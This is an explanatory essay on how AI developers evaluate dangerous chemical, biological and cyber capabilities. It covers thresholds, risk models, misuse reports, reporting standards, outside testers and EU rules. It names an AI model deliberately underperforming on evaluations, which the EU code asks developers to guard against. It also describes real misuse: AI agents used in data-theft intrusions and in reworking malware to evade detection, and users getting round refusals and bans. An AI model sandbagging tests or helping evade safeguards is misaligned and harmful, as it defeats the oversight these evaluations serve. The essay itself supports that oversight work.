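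Counting how many tests a model passed would be a poor way to combine these results. An earlier model had already beaten the experts on the virology test, so that result was no longer informative. Anthropic considered the weapons questions unreliable because of the human grading. The tests also covered different steps, so a reassuring result on one didn't offset a worrying result on another.

Deloitte's experts also spent three days questioning the model. They found that it posed substantially more risk in some parts of the route to a weapon, but that it made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

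One credible worrying result is enough to prevent a developer from ruling out a danger, even if other tests are reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. Anthropic could therefore reach a coherent decision although its test results conflicted. It couldn't rule out the danger, so it applied the safeguards.

The decision also depended on timing. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had chosen to prepare the protections before it had tested Opus 4, partly to gain practice in running them. It also says that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further work showed that the model didn't need them. A company without safeguards ready would have faced a harder choice between delaying the model and taking the risk.

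OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use other software. It classified the system as "High" in biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards required at that level. The threshold for that level was that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence of this. Its tests included written questions about biological threats and laboratory troubleshooting. Such tests can show that a model has relevant knowledge, but OpenAI had to judge whether a novice could use that knowledge.

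### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds in 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic treated its leading models as having reached CB-1, but whether they had reached CB-2 was harder to judge. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On 1 September, Anthropic also placed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, between CB-1 and CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It gave only vetted users access to Mythos 5.1 and released a related model, Claude Fable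 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.1's predecessor.

In *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reaches the CB-1 conclusion more simply. He reasons that Mythos 5.1 is at least as capable as Mythos 5 in dangerous areas, so Anthropic must treat it as CB-1 too, though he notes that some of the biology reviewers disagreed about its relative ability. Comparison works well here because a model that matches a dangerous one needs the same precautions, but it couldn't establish that Mythos 5.1 was still below CB-2.

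MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, finds that Anthropic based its determination mostly on assessments by experts and non-experts who probed the model. They found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and a reliable sense of when its technical advice was right. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May.

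Expert assessment is a reasonable way to look for qualities that no benchmark measures well, but deciding how much each weakness matters requires a separate judgement. For example, a model with poor strategic judgement can't replace a whole team of specialists, but it might still fill in for the one specialist a team lacks.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* similarly objects that if the only threshold is the final danger, any missing ability counts as a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. A company could commit in advance to intermediate levels that would each trigger more testing or stronger safeguards. Partial progress would then be a reason for caution, and a company that didn't act on it would have to explain why. More levels would mean more borderline cases, but a mistake about any one of them would matter less.

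The definition of the upper threshold has also changed. In 2025, Anthropic's equivalent threshold covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' documents, CB-2 later referred to help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". After a further revision, a model met the threshold only if it could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

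Anthropic called this change in wording a clarification. But Anthropic said Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers, and a model that can do that might well have met the threshold as it was worded before. Companies should be able to correct a badly written threshold. If they do so when a model is close to reaching it, they could apply both versions and report both results.

Anthropic has also moved away from yes-or-no thresholds in general. hugobowne's *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy adopted in February 2026 that puts more emphasis on overall risk assessments. This approach suits models that do well on most of the concrete tests, but it makes it harder for outsiders to predict what result would lead the company to hold a model back.

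In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed in his review of the model, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology research, and says only vetted organisations have access. Anthropic could therefore restrict the model without first settling whether it had crossed the threshold.

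### Estimating harm from test scores

Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system card that it is uncertain how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and that its best estimates rely on a probabilistic model. Risk models of this kind combine test results with estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is:

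200 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $100 million

A new model scores 60% on a hacking benchmark, and experts estimate that this skill level would raise the groups' success rate to 8%. Expected damage would then rise by $60 million a year, from $100 million to $160 million. If cheaper attacks also led the groups to make 50% more attempts, the increase would be $140 million a year.

A model like this lets a developer compare a benchmark score with a stated limit on harm. Like the safeguards safety case, it can also show which evidence to collect next. Here, a study of criminals' behaviour might be more useful than another hacking benchmark.

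The main objection is that the step from 60% on a benchmark to 8% in real attacks is a guess, and the arithmetic can make it look like a measurement. Errors also accumulate when a risk model multiplies several estimates. Suppose there are five, and the high end of each plausible range is three times the low end. If the errors are independent, the range for the answer spans a factor of about 12. If the experts all err in the same direction, it could span a factor of 243 (3⁵).

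Risk models are more useful for common crimes than for rare disasters. A developer can compare a forecast of ransomware losses with what happens over the next year and correct the risk model, but it can't do that for biological attacks that might happen once in several decades. For such attacks, a risk model can help evaluators choose what to test next, but a low estimate of harm is weak grounds for releasing an AI model.

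### Do evaluations exaggerate the risk or hide it?

Some critics think these methods make AI models look more dangerous than they are. Cheap benchmarks can raise false alarms, and the laboratory trial of novices found no significant advantage from using AI on its main measure. Tests that grade written plans also leave out the work of getting materials and making them function. Developers then add cautious assumptions at each stage. If a risk estimate multiplies five inputs and each is twice as high as it should be, the result is 32 times too high.

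Others think evaluations give false comfort. Goldstein and Sastry warn that a company that tests its model on a small scale may wrongly conclude that people can't misuse it, until the public discovers how. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the company's evaluation process "is breaking down" and wouldn't reliably give the right answer for a later model. A sound decision about one model is little evidence that the same process will work for a much more capable one.

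Evaluators can both overestimate and underestimate the risk of the same model. A written test may lead them to overestimate what a novice could do in a laboratory, while they overlook how much the model would help a trained scientist. Raising or lowering a single threshold would reduce one error and increase the other, so the developer needs separate tests for novices and trained scientists.

### Evidence from actual misuse

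Goldstein and Sastry divide the assessment of malicious use into three stages: whether a system could plausibly serve a harmful purpose, how well it does so, and whether people actually use it that way. Evaluations before release address the first two stages. After release, evaluators can use records of actual misuse to check whether they imagined the right attackers and tasks.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In its cyber cases, Anthropic found lone operators and small criminal groups running campaigns against many victims. Anthropic thinks these campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One criminal used AI agents to do nearly all the work of taking data from about 200 customers of a software company. This is evidence that models are useful in real intrusions, not just in practice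 networks.

In another case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its software, and to rework the software when they had. Tests on practice networks without defenders can't measure that ability.

None of these cases had a control group, so Anthropic judged how much AI added rather than measuring it. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved Fable or Mythos. That may be because the stronger safeguards and restricted access worked, or because criminals found the other models good enough.

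The biological evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support weapons development as well as medicine. It doesn't assert that these researchers intended harm, and it takes the cases as evidence of state-linked researchers evading its controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats." A separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

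Outside experts interpret the cases very differently. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. In Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz says nobody can tell from the published cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. He notes that the pathogens are current public health threats and that scientists may evade regional blocks just to get the best tools. Koblentz's interpretation is better supported, because the published evidence shows who used the models and for what research, but not why.

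Even so, the cases are a useful check on the threat profiles. The people involved were working scientists, whereas Anthropic had designed its biological classifier mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. In the two cases involving toxins, the classifier let most of the work through, as Anthropic had intended. The company concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, a conclusion that an evaluation limited to novices would not have led to.

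The cases also show that a developer cannot assume a refused user will give up. One platform sent the requests that Claude refused to another company's model, and its operator regained access to Claude within days of a ban. In another case, classifiers on stronger models limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help.

Such records miss a great deal, because careful attackers are harder to detect and a developer of downloadable models may never see how people use them. Anthropic knew of no other private company that had published evidence of possible biological weapons work on its platform. A lack of known attacks is also weak evidence of safety when attacks are rare. If a model raised the yearly chance of a disaster tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, there would still be a 99% chance of none the following year.

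A developer can learn more from these records if it writes down its predictions before release, including who it expects to misuse the model and how. NIST's list of documents a developer might keep includes a comparison of past risk assessments with the actual impact of deployed models. In cybercrime, where incidents are frequent, a few years of such comparisons could show whether a developer's evaluations tend to exaggerate or miss the danger.

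## Reporting and outside checking

Outsiders can compare a developer's predictions with later misuse only if the developer has published what it tested and how. Even a small omission can change what a score seems to mean. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, which helped design the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every right answer, and on which o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

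*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses this case to show why reports need detail. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But readers also needed to know that the easier format might not distinguish between the two models.

### What a report should contain

NIST says a developer should record how it chose its threat profiles and why it thinks they cover enough. For capability tests, the developer should record the tasks used for each profile, the results, a representative sample of the data, and enough detail about prompts, settings and AI judges for someone else to repeat the test. The developer should also explain how the tasks relate to the misuse and where that link is uncertain.

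For red-teaming, NIST asks for the team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time, and for the team's own interpretation of the outcome. The team's interpretation is useful because a developer may treat a failed attack as evidence of safety when the team thinks it just ran out of time. The record of the release decision should list the safeguards, the level of access that each form of release gives, and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

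*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, baselines, and interpretation. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and AI graders, so about 23 apply to a typical test. Under the interpretation criteria, a developer should state what results would have changed its conclusion, how long it had to study the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed.

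STREAM assesses only how an evaluation is reported, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad one. It also leaves out trials with human participants. For those, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for reporting details such as the model version, prompts, interface, checks on whether participants followed the rules, and departures from the original plan. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's weights or training data, so they need the logs and prompts to work out what happened.

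### How three companies' reports compared

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's did so for at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind's for at most 5 of 19.

All three reports completely failed the same seven criteria. None included sample questions, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The companies could have filled some other gaps by copying one another. For example, only Google gave confidence intervals for its virology score, but it left out the expert scores that the others included.

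Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model did, which biased that comparison in the model's favor.

All three companies published these reports before STREAM existed. Reed and colleagues chose the reports partly for their detail, so the sample probably makes the industry look better than it was. The three reviewers had helped to write STREAM, but they invited the companies to dispute the scores. The reviewers recommended repeating the exercise for newer models, but nobody appears to have published a second round by early December 2026.

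### Reading a 2026 system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, has a long biology section with much of the detail a reader needs. The table compares that section with a short checklist drawn from NIST and STREAM. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's thresholds for help with known and new weapons, respectively.

| What a reader needs | What Anthropic published | What remains unclear |
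|---|---|---|
| Threat profile | People with basic technical training for CB-1, and a well-resourced team for CB-2 | The attackers' budgets and time |
| Sample tasks | A description of each test | What an actual question and a good answer look like |
| Model version | An earlier helpful-only version for red-teaming and several CB-1 scores, and the final version for automated CB-2 tests | How much the two versions differ |
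| Elicitation | Time, tokens and tools for the automated CB-2 tests | How long the expert red team worked |
| Number of runs | Eight attempts per condition on the automated CB-2 tests | The number of attempts on the long virology tasks |
| Baseline | 57 people on one design test, and the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test | How people would do on the other automated CB-2 test |
| Grading | The experts' scoring scales, and known faults in one automatic grader | How closely the red team's scores would agree on the same piece of work |
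| Decision rule | Score thresholds for automated tests, and four weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 | What combination of results would have led to the opposite conclusion |

Readers can use these details to check some of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test and published scores from both versions. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% with the old software and 59% with the new, while Claude Opus 5 went from 59% to 55%. The ranking reversed, so a gap of three or four points on this test is too small to show which model is better. Anthropic also considers these differences unimportant.

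On one of the long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.80. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell whether the score would stay above the threshold if the test were repeated. This uncertainty matters little for the decision, because Anthropic already treated the model as having reached CB-1.

The CB-2 decision is harder to check. Anthropic based it on four weaknesses in the model, including poor strategic judgement and occasional misrepresentation of the scientific literature. Experts had observed these mainly in the earlier helpful-only version, where Anthropic suspects they are somewhat worse than in the final one. The tests may therefore have made Mythos 5.1 look further from CB-2 than it is. Anthropic says it readily observed similar weaknesses in the final version, and that the difference modestly reduces its confidence. Someone who read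 only the card's summary would miss this problem, because Anthropic writes there that it ran all the evaluations on the final version.

Contrary evidence comes from an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise in this exercise.

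That is close to what the CB-2 threshold is about, but Anthropic doesn't explain in the card how it weighed this against the four weaknesses. Anthropic describes no team that worked without the model, so we can't tell from the exercise how much the model contributed to the generalists' success. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but nobody tested this.

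Another comparison changes several things at once. In a test of RNA sequence design, the model normally had two hours and a million tokens. In a second condition, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and reports on eight earlier attempts, and it did better on every measure. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model learns well from earlier work, but the extra time or tokens might also explain the gain.

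Anthropic also mentions uplift trials among its evidence, but the biology section reports no participant numbers, control group or results for a controlled trial. A reader can follow most of the automated scores but has to trust Anthropic's judgement on CB-2. That judgement affects later models too. Three weeks later, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, partly because the newer model hadn't improved on several of the weaknesses found in Mythos 5.1.

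### What developers can't publish

Some details should stay secret. Publishing a full set of test questions and answers could guide an attacker, and the answers might end up in later models' training data. NIST also warns that describing safeguards in too much detail could make them ineffective. Developers also have a commercial reason for secrecy, because their elicitation methods may help competitors.

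None of this justifies withholding details that would not help anyone build a weapon, such as the number of attempts, the version tested and how closely the graders agreed. Most of the details missing from the Mythos 5.1 table are of this kind.

For sensitive material, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends publishing a sample question with the dangerous parts removed. Readers can then see whether the model had to recall a fact or plan a long procedure, though they can't judge whether the answer would work. The developer can also state how difficult the question is compared with the rest. Publishing one question spoils much less of the test than publishing the whole set.

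A developer can instead give the full details to an independent body, which then publishes a statement about them. The statement is much stronger if the body's own experts checked the answers and repeated some runs than if the body only confirms that it received the test questions. NIST suggests that a developer might share the most sensitive details only with national security authorities. Officials can then compare the test with secret information about real attackers, but the public has to trust their conclusion.

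Companies can also publish a shortened version of a longer internal document. For example, the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) omits sensitive parts and includes a section on the scope of those removals.

Secrecy makes it easier to hide unfavourable results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reports, includes the question of whether evaluators left out tests they ran on earlier versions of a model. It also suggests that developers publish a hash of a secret test plan. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. A trusted checker can later confirm that the developer didn't alter its plan after seeing the results. This works only if the developer has to account for every plan it registers, because otherwise it could register several and reveal the most convenient one.

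### Outside evaluators and their access

Outside evaluators can check claims that readers can't, if they get a suitable version of the model and enough time. SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The model scored higher than the human experts on SecureBio's question sets, and its results on longer tasks were strong but less conclusive. OpenAI switched off the filter again for the testing described in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

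Switching off a filter doesn't remove refusals that the model learned in training. Eight days is enough to run many automated tests, but not to repeat Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial.

Evaluators of other risks describe similar limits. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1 to study whether it could automate AI research. METR could see the model's reasoning, and Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR worked without payment and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit it first. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) again had limited access before release, and it refers readers to a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic that drew on much more internal information.

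More access doesn't help if the tests are too easy. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said it would need to develop additional hard tasks to set one by testing alone.

Independence also depends on who controls publication. If an outside evaluator doesn't publish its own report, readers may see only the parts of the test that the developer includes in its system card. SecureBio has published some reports separately from the developers. It follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and adds its own principles on independence and transparency.

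Companies have some reason to cooperate with outside testers, because outside testing can improve their reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with various outside testers. Internal checks are often weak. Stelling and colleagues gave the safety policies of seven out of twelve companies a zero for internal audit.

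Government testers have also depended on developers' cooperation. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements to give the US institute that became CAISI access to major new models before and after release. That December, the American and British institutes published the results of their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1. The UK AI Security Institute has since tested other unreleased models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

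Governments don't need a developer's permission to test a model that anyone can download. CAISI assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, in July 2026 and found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. Such a test is more independent, but it comes too late to influence the release. Outsiders benefit only if the government publishes the results, and CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its research by November.

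### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

The code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be internally and externally valid, and reproducible by others. Developers must try to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve, and reduce the risk that a model deliberately underperforms. They must also give testers adequate time, computing power and access to the model.

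Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, with two main exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched properly and found no suitable evaluators. The second exception could matter in biology, where few outside groups have both the expertise and the secure facilities.

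Developers send their full safety reports to the EU's AI Office. They must publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so European officials may see evidence that the public doesn't.

At the end of 2026 the code is still voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Developers that don't sign the code have to show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers with models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

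The code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, so what developers must do in practice depends on the methods available. Ziosi and colleagues find a significant shortage of widely adopted, high-quality evaluations. A developer could therefore meet the standard with a test that still leaves much doubt about the real risk.
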